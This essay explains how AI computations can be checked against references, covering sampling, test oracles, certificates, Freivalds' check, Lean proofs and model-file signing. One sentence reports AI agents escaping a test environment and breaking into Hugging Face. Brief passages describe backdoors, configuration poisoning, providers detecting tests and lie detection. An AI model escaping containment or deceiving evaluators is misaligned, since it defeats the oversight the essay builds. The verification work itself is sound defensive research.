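# Checking an AI computation against a reference: when it can be done, how, and what governance can rest on it

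## What is computed when a model answers, and what a reference is

A verification gate is a step in a process that lets a result through only if it passes a stated check against a reference, which is something the checker already trusts. Software distribution has long used such gates. A publisher posts a program's hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the file, and the user's computer rejects any download whose hash differs. Finding a different file with the same hash is infeasible, so a match shows that the download is the publisher's file.

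AI computations fit this pattern less neatly. A language model produces a reply through billions of arithmetic operations, often with deliberate randomness, on machines that the reader usually cannot inspect. Companies, regulators and governments still want rules on which model may run, how, and within what limits. Whether a gate can enforce such a rule depends on what the computation can be compared with, which in turn depends on how a model produces a reply.

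### From prompt to reply

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant that runs on a language model hosted by another company, and a customer asks, "What is the monthly payment on a $200,000 mortgage at 6% over 30 years?"

Before any question arrives, the host loads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, into the memory of its processors. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, then answers a prompt. The server cuts the prompt into short pieces of text called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It then runs a forward pass, which feeds the tokens through the layers of the network, applies the weights at each layer, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, uses the logits to pick one token. The server appends that token to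 the text and repeats the forward pass and sampling on the longer text until the sampler picks a token that marks the end, or the reply reaches a length limit or contains a stop phrase.

The sampler introduces chance into the answer. Most modern serving programs use a procedure called Gumbel-Max, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes. For each token *i*, the sampler draws a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplies it by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and adds the product to the logit ℓᵢ. It then picks the token with the highest sum, ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ. (Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens beforehand.) Suppose the reply so far is "The monthly payment is $1," and the next token could be "199", with a logit of 5.0, or "200", with a logit of 4.1. At a temperature of 1, draws of 0.3 and 0.9 give sums of 5.3 and 5.0, so the sampler picks "199". Draws of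 0.1 and 1.6 give 5.1 and 5.7, so it picks "200" and the customer reads $1,200. At a temperature of 0, the draws have no effect and the sampler always picks the token with the highest logit.

The draws look random to the customer, but they come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Anyone with the same logits, settings and seed will therefore pick the same token.

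Forward passes come in two kinds. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens at once, stores intermediate results for reuse, and produces the first token of the reply. In decoding, it adds one token per pass. Decoding one request at a time uses the hardware poorly, because the processor has to read all the weights from memory to produce a single token, so servers handle many requests in the same pass. Between passes, the server adds new requests to this batch and removes finished ones (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoRun*). The software keeps the mortgage question separate from other users' prompts, but the size and shape of the batch can still alter the last digits of the question's logits, and this occasionally changes a token.

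A checker who has the finished reply can run the prompt and reply through the model together, as one long prefill, and get the logits at every position in a single pass. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decoding, so checking a reply can take much less computing time than generating it.

### Specification, reference and gate

To check the mortgage reply, somebody has to state what should have run. This full description of the computation, called the specification, covers the weights, number formats, software, sampling settings, seed and input. Leaving any of these out creates room for dispute. For example, operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the quantized version keeps the original's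 name but behaves differently numerically. They add that serving software, which translates the model's operations into hardware-specific routines, can also change the results even when the model file stays the same.

The prover is the party that ran the computation and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Here the hosting company is the prover, and the bank might be the verifier. What the bank needs is a reference, which can take several forms:

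- a stored value, such as the hash of the approved weights;
- a trusted re-run of the same request under the same specification;
- a known relation, such as the standard loan formula, which gives $1,199.10 whichever model produced the reply;
- a calibrated distribution, which the verifier builds by collecting results from runs it knows to be honest, perhaps on several types of hardware, and noting how far they scatter. A new result is suspect only if it falls outside that range.

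With a verification gate, the system sends the reply if one of these comparisons gives a match and holds it back if there is a mismatch. A bank employee's judgment that the reply is sensible may be valuable, but it is not a gate in this sense.

### Four questions about one reply

"Verified" can mean at least four different things when someone applies it to the mortgage reply:

- The file question: is this the model file that someone approved?
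- The execution question: did the host run the specified computation on it?
- The answer question: is the reply right?
- The behaviour question: is the reply acceptable?

A yes to one of these questions still leaves much to show before we can answer yes to the next.

The host can load exactly the approved weights and then compute something else with them. Karvonen and colleagues recount a case at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where a bug in the serving system kept the sampler from picking the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, because the fault was in the sampling. In the mortgage case, such a bug would make the sampler discard "199" even though the model gave it the highest score. Karvonen and colleagues also cite tests of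 vendors that host Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI. Some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation, on coarse statistics about how the model called external tools. Figures like these show that something differs from the reference, but they don't by themselves show whether the file or the computation is wrong.

Another limit of a matching hash is that it authenticates the file but doesn't show how the file was made, so the approved model may already have been tampered with. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who compromises a training cluster and plants a backdoor in a model whose paperwork is in order.

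An answer may be wrong even when the host executed the computation correctly. With the earlier draws of 0.1 and 1.6, the host followed the specification exactly, and the customer still read $1,200. A trusted re-run with the same seed repeats the mistake and prints $1,200 again, so the gate opens. Nor does a correct answer show that the host ran the specified model, since a cheaper model that it had secretly substituted might well print $1,199.10.

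A reply can be unacceptable even when the answer in it is correct. For example, the assistant might give a customer the correct payment and add what the customer's neighbour pays. Both figures match the bank's records, but the reply breaks a privacy rule, and applying that rule takes a person or a system able to recognise a breach. The behaviour question also covers more than the model. Many products pass the model's output through guardrails, which are filters that block or rewrite it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a deployed system can therefore behave quite differently from the model tested alone. If the specification omits the filter, a faithful re-run of the model will reproduce its original output, even if the filter blocked or rewrote that output before it reached the customer.

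Research on verifying international AI agreements makes a similar distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking of declared computations into two subgoals, verifying that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed" and verifying that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the replay of recorded inputs and outputs at one stage of its scheme and the assessment of legal compliance at the next. It makes sense to replay first because, although replay cannot determine whether the behaviour is acceptable, without it the assessor may be judging a model or a record unrelated to what actually ran.

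### Who asks, and what they can see

A customer such as the bank usually cares most about execution, that is, whether the host is running the model it charges for. The host has a motive to substitute a smaller or quantized model, which costs less to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) test statistically whether replies from the service follow the same distribution as replies from the advertised model. The test needs a reference, which is a set of samples from the advertised model obtained from a trustworthy source. The customer can generate these samples independently if the model's weights are published, but has no copy to run if the model is closed.

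The customer also sees little of the computation. The most useful addition would be log-probabilities, which are the logits rescaled to show how likely the model rates each token, but providers have been withdrawing them. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned the top twenty tokens at each position, whereas GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Customers are also losing control over the sampler. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and states that "determinism is not guaranteed" even when a customer uses it.

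Even the settings that providers offer may not work as documented. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports 270 trial calls made to find out which settings providers honoured. One provider refused a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6, and some model names changed what they pointed to during the audit. Many published auditing methods assume far more access than these settings give. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) lists internal activations, traces of the run and trusted instrumentation among these methods' requirements, and proposes using summaries of a model's reasoning instead.

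An evaluator who tested a model before release worries instead about whether the system now in use is the one that passed. What evaluators can see depends largely on what they negotiate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks access from the reply text, through token probabilities, to the network's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and measures how well an auditor performs at each level. In detecting lies told by four open-weight language models, access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference. Further layers did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data. That finding concerns the behaviour question, and an auditor who only wants to confirm the model's identity may need something else.

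In practice, access can fall far short of that scale. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

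The operator, the company that runs the servers, has full access to the weights, logits, logs and hardware. It is both prover and verifier, and mostly looks for its own faults. That access should make checking easy, but someone still has to choose a reference and run the check. Anthropic's sampling bug went unnoticed for weeks despite such access.

How much a regulator can see depends on its legal powers, which are now broad in the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request, among other things, internal access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation when it evaluates a general-purpose AI model. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have, if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission may also require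 the provider to switch off logging that would record its visits. This matters because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a dishonest provider that recognises a test from the prompts or the network address could serve something better during the test.

Checking is hardest for a rival state verifying compliance with a treaty. It has the strongest reasons to distrust the prover, which in turn has the strongest reasons to show it nothing, since weights and user data are both secrets worth stealing. In the scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, devices on the cables of a data centre hash all the traffic that enters and leaves, and the verifier receives only the hashes. If the verifier later challenges a record, the prover sends the underlying data to a separate secure facility, which replays the computation without revealing the contents to the verifier. Testing the other state's public products from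 outside would be far simpler, but Baker and colleagues note that it would miss any system never offered to the public. Unlike the bank, a state therefore has to find out whether any undeclared computation took place, and a gate cannot establish this even if it checks every declared reply perfectly.

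## Deciding whether an output can be checked at all

A verifier may have nothing to compare a result with, even when the host declares the computation and hands over every record of it. Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. A "test oracle" is whatever determines if a program's output is correct for a given input, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978.

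Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too hard in practice. She included programs that people write to find an answer they don't have. Much of what people now ask of AI is of this kind. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) recounts a later survey by Earl Barr and colleagues, which reviewed the known ways to obtain an oracle and found that a strong one is often missing.

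### Six conditions for a check

An output can be checked only if someone has specified the function, meaning which outputs count as correct for each input. No such function exists when a customer asks the bank's assistant whether to repay a mortgage over 15 years or 30. Specifications are often missing even in software testing. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one, and just over half of these oracles use no specification. They can therefore test undocumented code, but a developer who disputes a verdict has little basis for challenging it.

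The verifier also needs a record of the inputs that is complete enough to pose the same problem again. Suppose the bank keeps each question and reply, but the host silently adds a page of current interest rates to every question and doesn't keep the page. If a reply quotes the wrong rate, nobody can tell later whether the model misread the page or the page was wrong.

Checking an output requires its inputs and either a reference for them or a way to compute one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computing each on average. Outsiders could not test that account by rerunning the procedure, because they did not have the model.

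Checking an output also requires a rule for what counts as a match. One run of the assistant might give "$1,199.10" and another "roughly $1,200", and somebody has to decide whether the rule compares characters, cents or whole dollars. It's hard to write any rule for longer texts, because two summaries of the same contract may both be accurate and have almost no sentences in common.

The reference should be independent of the party being checked. If a coding model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the tests will probably contain the same misreading, and the program will pass. Mughal and Bilal describe systems in which one model writes several versions of a program and treats their agreement as the expected answer. They consider this less independent than comparing existing programs, which they consider less independent than using a separately developed reference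 program.

Finally, the verifier must have the resources to run the check. Anthropic used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable mathematics, and asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine it. Buzzard recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the 13 million lines of code quickly exhausted his own machine's memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

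Whether a condition holds depends on what the verifier wants to check. No function gives the right answer to the customer who asks whether to choose a 15-year or a 30-year mortgage, but the bank may still be able to check that the host ran the model as specified.

### Known answers and repeated runs

Some references catch more errors than others. They are listed here roughly from strongest to weakest, but the order can differ in particular cases. For example, Mughal and Bilal point out that a defective specification may deserve less trust than a well-tested reference program.

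A stored known answer is the most direct reference. In an example from Rigger and Su, a tester gives a faulty sorting program the list [3, 1, 2], having written down [1, 2, 3] as the expected result. The program returns [1, 2, 1], so the tester has found a bug. A benchmark with an answer key works the same way for a language model. Stored answers cover only the inputs on the list, so passing doesn't establish that the output is correct for other inputs, which are usually the ones the user cares about.

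A trusted re-run can check any input that the verifier can replay, but it takes the specified computation itself as the standard. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle derived from existing code catches later changes to the code but misses bugs that were already there. Replaying a language model has the same limit, so a faithful re-run of the mortgage question could print $1,200 again.

### Certificates and program checkers

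A certificate is extra output that makes an answer easy to check, even for someone who could not have found the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input *x* and return an answer *y* and a certificate, or witness, *w*. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, then accepts or rejects *x*, *y* and *w* together.

Their first example, deciding whether a graph is bipartite, is like asking whether a host can split guests between two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the host has to trust it. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also returns a seating plan, which the host can check one quarrel at a time. If the answer is no, it also returns a ring with an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next, such as Ann with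 Bob, Bob with Cal, and Cal with Ann. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number. The host can check the ring without knowing how the program found it or that every impossible guest list contains one.

McConnell and colleagues require that the witness be trivial to check and that there be a simple argument that a valid witness implies a correct answer. If the checker rejects, the answer may be wrong or only the witness may be, and the user discards the result either way. Certificates are attractive for AI because the verifier doesn't need to trust the source of the answer, which could be a buggy program, a rival company or a language model that usually guesses wrong.

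Good certificates do not exist for every problem. When McConnell and colleagues wrote, programs could decide in time proportional to a network's size whether it stays connected after losing any two nodes, but the best known certifying programs took time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Any deterministic program can produce a weak kind of witness with little extra computation, but the construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a language model that answers questions about mortgages. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) uses cryptography to show that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate. For a language model, that certificate would establish that the model produced a particular reply, but the reply could still be false.

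Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of checking programs that return no witness. Their checker may run the program on other inputs that it selects. As McConnell and colleagues summarize it, the checker must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on another input, the checker may accept or reject.

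Later work by Blum and others used the same freedom to correct answers as well as check them. Suppose a program adds correctly for most pairs of numbers but fails on a few. To add 37 and 45, the user draws a random number *r* and uses the program to compute 37 + *r* and 45 − *r*, then to add the two results. This replaces one addition on which the program might fail with three additions on random inputs.

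### Freivalds' check, worked through

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check a matrix multiplication without a witness. This is relevant to AI because matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a language model's forward pass.

Suppose a prover claims that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. Freivalds' verifier checks this without multiplying *A* by *B* again. It draws a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s, computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is the product, the two always agree.

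Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the prover returns [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with an error in the last entry. If the verifier draws *r* = (1, 0), then *Br* = (5, 7) and *A*(*Br*) = (1·5 + 2·7, 3·5 + 4·7) = (19, 43). *Cr* is also (19, 43), so the false product passes. The error sits in the second column, which this vector multiplies by zero. If the verifier draws (0, 1), then *Br* = (6, 8) and *A*(*Br*) = (22, 50), while *Cr* = (22, 51), and the mismatch exposes the error. Only four vectors are possible here:

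| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | catches the error |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | catches the error |

Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove that a false product of any size passes the check at most half the time. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If the product is false, *D* has a nonzero entry *d*ᵢⱼ. The check misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Entry *i* of *Dr* is the sum of *d*ᵢₖ·*r*ₖ over all *k*. Suppose the verifier has drawn every coordinate of *r* except *r*ⱼ. Switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by *d*ᵢⱼ, so the sum is zero for at most one of the two values, and a random choice of *r*ⱼ misses the error with probability at most one half.

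Each new random vector halves this bound, so *k* trials miss an error with probability at most 1/2ᵏ (UIUC course slides, 2019). For twenty trials, that is at most 1 in 1,048,576, or less than one in a million.

For matrices of realistic size, Freivalds' check takes far fewer multiplications than recomputing the product. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the standard way takes 4,096³, or about 68.7 billion, multiplications. One trial of the check consists of three products of a matrix and a vector, which take 3 × 4,096², or about 50 million. Twenty trials take about one billion, roughly 68 times fewer than recomputation. The verifier can reduce the work further by drawing the vector's coordinates from a wider range. If the matrices hold whole numbers modulo a prime *d*, and the verifier draws each coordinate from 0 to *d* − 1, a single trial misses a wrong product with probability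 at most 1/*d*, according to University of Washington's *CSE525*. With a prime just above a million, one trial is about as reliable as twenty with 0s and 1s, and takes about 1,365 times fewer multiplications than recomputation.

The verifier must draw *r* after the prover has fixed *C*, because a prover that knows *r* will be (1, 0) can fill the second column of *C* with anything. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas models usually run with rounded numbers, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* may differ slightly even when the prover is honest. A verifier can require whole-number arithmetic or accept small differences, but accepting them lets a dishonest prover hide small errors.

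### Second programs, relations and distributions

Most tasks have no check as neat as this one. For those tasks, the verifier may compare the output with that of a second program, written independently to the same specification. Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker named such a program a pseudo-oracle in 1981. This comparison is now called differential testing, and Rigger and Su apply it to their faulty sorting program by giving the same random lists to two other sorting programs. A mismatch shows that at least one program has a bug, but not which one. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two programmers can misread a specification in the same way. Two language models that learned from much the same text may likewise share a misconception, so their agreement on a fact is weaker evidence than it looks.

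A verifier who has only one program and no right answers can still test it by knowing how its outputs for two inputs must be related. This is called metamorphic testing, and Rigger and Su date the idea to a 1998 technical report by Chen and colleagues. For sorting, removing an element from the input should remove the same element from the output and change nothing else. The faulty program turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 1], so it should turn [3, 1] into [1, 1]. It returns [1, 3] instead, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong without knowing how to sort either list.

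A relation can also hold between two wrong answers. Doubling a loan at the same rate and term doubles the monthly payment. If the bank's assistant gives $1,200 for a $200,000 loan and $2,400 for a $400,000 loan, it passes this check, though the correct payments are $1,199.10 and $2,398.20.

*Retromorphic Testing* (Yu and Guo, 2023) gives a subtler example with the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a sequence of measurements into the strengths of its frequencies. The program being tested has a wrong constant in its formula. For the input [1, 0, 1, 0] it returns [2, 1, 0, 0], in whole numbers, instead of [2, 0, 2, 0]. In a correct transform, adding 1 to the first measurement raises every output by 1. The faulty program also satisfies this relation, returning [3, 2, 1, 1], because the formula multiplies the first measurement by 1 whatever the constant is. Yu and Guo then run the output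 through the inverse transform, which should restore the original sequence but gives [0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32], exposing the bug. A relation can only catch errors that would break it, so the tester has to consider which errors those are.

A statistical distribution is the weakest reference for checking a single output, because a wrong result within the usual range passes and a correct but unusual one may fail. It is more informative when many outputs are compared with it.

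### A machine-checked proof and a piece of advice

In mathematics, a verifier can establish a lot about an AI's answer while knowing almost nothing about the AI. Xena reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. In Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement and proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against basic rules of logic. The proof thus serves as a certificate, and readers don't need to know which model wrote it or whether anybody tampered with the weights.

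The proof can be far too long for a person to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof. A group of independent mathematicians ran several checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in different languages. Running several of them is differential testing applied to the checker, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

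The kernel does not check whether the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and would reject only an attempted proof.

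Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who knew only that the code passed the kernel could easily think the kernel had checked the proof of the conjecture.

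Comparing statements is often quick for an expert, but not always. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Five physicists made this comparison for OpenAI's proof of the existence of Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language. Dividing the work this way was sensible because the kernel could check the proof's steps, but only people could say what the problem was.

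A paper that accompanies a formal proof needs its own check. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the accompanying paper. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but the Lean code does not verify the argument in the paper.

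By contrast, a verifier can check only parts of the assistant's advice to repay the mortgage over 15 years, such as the monthly payments and the total interest. The recommendation itself contains no statement to formalise, and it depends as much on the customer's tolerance for risk and plans for the next decade as on the arithmetic. Similarly, a verifier can check an essay's quotations and dates against references, but there is no reference for its overall quality.

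Developers often use a second language model to grade the text instead. Mughal and Bilal stress that "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a system reaches a verdict but doesn't explain why anyone should trust that verdict. They suggest asking what one could cite to defend it. If the judge applies a written rule, such as "state the total interest for both terms", a critic can check the reply against the rule. If the judge relies only on what it learned in training, the critic can do little except ask another judge. A bank can still withhold every reply that scores below 7 out of 10, and an auditor can rerun the judge to confirm the score, but this wouldn't verify that the advice is good.

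### What Rice's theorem rules out

The checks described so far apply to single outputs. A regulator would often prefer a guarantee about everything a system might do, and people sometimes take a theorem from 1953 to settle whether such a guarantee is possible.

The theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

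No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a customer's account number. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether any program *P* stops on an input *x*. Someone could write a new program *Q* that runs *P* on *x*, discards whatever *P* prints, and then prints an account number. *Q* prints the number exactly when *P* stops, so applying the procedure to *Q* would show whether *P* stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case.

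McConnell and colleagues describe a program that takes ten other programs, written for an idealised computer, and outputs ten random bits as guesses about which of them will stop. It succeeds if at least one guess is right, which happens with probability 1,023/1,024, yet there seems to be no way to check its output.

The theorem does not, however, rule out checking a run that has finished. A particular reply is a short text, so a simple search can show whether it contains an account number. A filter can run that search on every reply before the customer sees it.

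Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. For example, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new version correct for every possible input. The theorem rules out only a procedure that would succeed for every program. A gate doesn't need such a procedure, because it can require a proof from the supplier and reject any program that arrives without one. McConnell and colleagues cite an existing method, proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of untrusted software attaches a proof that it obeys a stated safety policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the software. Such a gate will reject some harmless programs, but that may be an acceptable tradeoff.

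Rice's theorem does not apply to finite systems. A language model with fixed weights, fixed number formats and limits on the length of prompts and replies has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a tester could try them all with every possible seed and answer any precise question about its replies. In practice, testing even a model on its own this way would take too much computation, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. The theorem becomes more relevant when the model writes programs and runs them, because it rules out a general procedure for predicting what arbitrary programs will do.

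Proofs and exhaustive tests both need an exactly stated property, such as "never prints an account number from this list." Neither method can check whether a system "gives sound mortgage advice" until someone replaces that phrase with a narrower, exact property.

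## Hashing model files and hashing outputs

A computer can determine exactly whether two files contain the same bytes, without any knowledge of language models, so checks on a model usually start with its files. The same comparison usually fails for the model's replies, even when the host is honest.

### What a cryptographic hash guarantees

SHA-256 is a common hash function for model files. It produces a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is one word or a 140-gigabyte model. The same input always gives the same value, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. The value for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

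Security rests on what an attacker cannot feasibly do:

- find an input that produces a given hash (preimage resistance);
- find a second file with the same hash as a given file (second-preimage resistance);
- find any two different files that share a hash (collision resistance).

Second-preimage resistance stops an outsider from swapping the bank's approved model for another with the same hash. Collision resistance stops the supplier from preparing a harmless model and a harmful one with the same hash, then submitting the first for approval and shipping the second. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. Researchers have produced collisions for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a gate should name the function it relies on.

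A company can also publish the hash of weights that it keeps secret. If an inspector later gains access to the weights, hashing them shows whether they are the ones the company originally hashed. A published value that binds its maker to particular data in this way is called a commitment. The hash conceals the weights because nobody could guess them. It would not conceal a reply of "yes" or "no", since anyone could hash both words and compare the results with the published hash. To hide data that is easy to guess, the maker adds a secret random number before hashing.

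### From weight files to a signed manifest

Large models usually come in many files. A Merkle tree lets the verifier check one file without reading the rest, which a single hash of all the files would not allow. Suppose the weights are in four files, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each file, then hashes the values for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. To check only file C, the verifier needs C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. It hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, then hashes that value together with the combined hash of A and B, and compares the final result with the root.

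The saving grows with the number of pieces. A 140-gigabyte model cut into one-megabyte pieces has 140,000 pieces, and linking any one of them to the root takes at most 18 hashes of 32 bytes each. A tree also reduces the work of updating the hashes. As *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out, fine-tuning may change only some of a model's parameters, in which case the operator needs to rehash only the changed pieces and the values above them. But checking a few pieces does not show that the rest are unaltered. A verifier who picks 100 of the 140,000 pieces at random will miss a single altered piece more than 99.9% of the time.

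The root, or a plain list of hashes, still has to reach the verifier unaltered. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site can also replace the hash printed beside it. The publisher therefore signs the root or list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The current specification for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its hash, and a single signature over the whole manifest. The manifest is a flat list instead of a tree of many levels, but it works on the same principle, because changing any file changes its hash and invalidates the signature.

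To fix the whole specification, and not only the weights, the manifest for the bank's assistant would have to cover:

- the weight files and their number format;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the template that arranges a customer's message for the model;
- the serving software, with its exact version;
- the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation;
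- the sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p.

One OMS signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Support for custom fields was still planned when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, but an operator can write the system prompt and sampling settings into a file and include it in the signature. The seed and the customer's question change with every request, so they belong in the record of the request.

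*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that operators commonly sign only part of the model bundle, such as the weights, while templates and configuration files continue to change afterwards. The attack in that paper works through the unsigned files. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

OpenSSF's tool for OMS, model-signing, is a command-line program and a Python library. One command signs a model's folder, and another checks the folder against a signature and the expected signer's identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. The October release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), is still labeled "alpha".

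Publishers can use the tool with their own keys or with Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the service issues a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or a training job. The certificate stays valid just long enough to sign one model, and then the signature and certificate go into a public log. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

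### Comparing at load time

A signature has no effect until somebody checks it. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, observes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but operators have to set up the check manually when they download a model for serving. He studied KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. In its usual setup, KServe downloads the model every time it starts another copy of the server. It doesn't check the files against any reference, even though the contents of the download address may have changed since the last download.

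Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's operators put the model's expected hash in the server's configuration. The downloader would hash the files as they arrive, and the server would not start if the result differed from the expected hash. In his measurements, reading the files again after the download to hash them added up to 53% to delivery time, but hashing them during the download added less than 0.1%, so delay is a weak reason to skip the check.

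The proposed check runs once, before the server starts. Another program with access to the same storage could alter the files between the check and their use. If the main server program crashes and restarts by itself, it rereads the stored files without a new check. Kliukovkin's design makes the folder read-only for the model server, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### What a match proves

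A match proves that the verifier hashed the approved bytes. If the manifest carries a valid signature, the verifier also knows that someone with the signing key approved them, though the model may still be a bad one.

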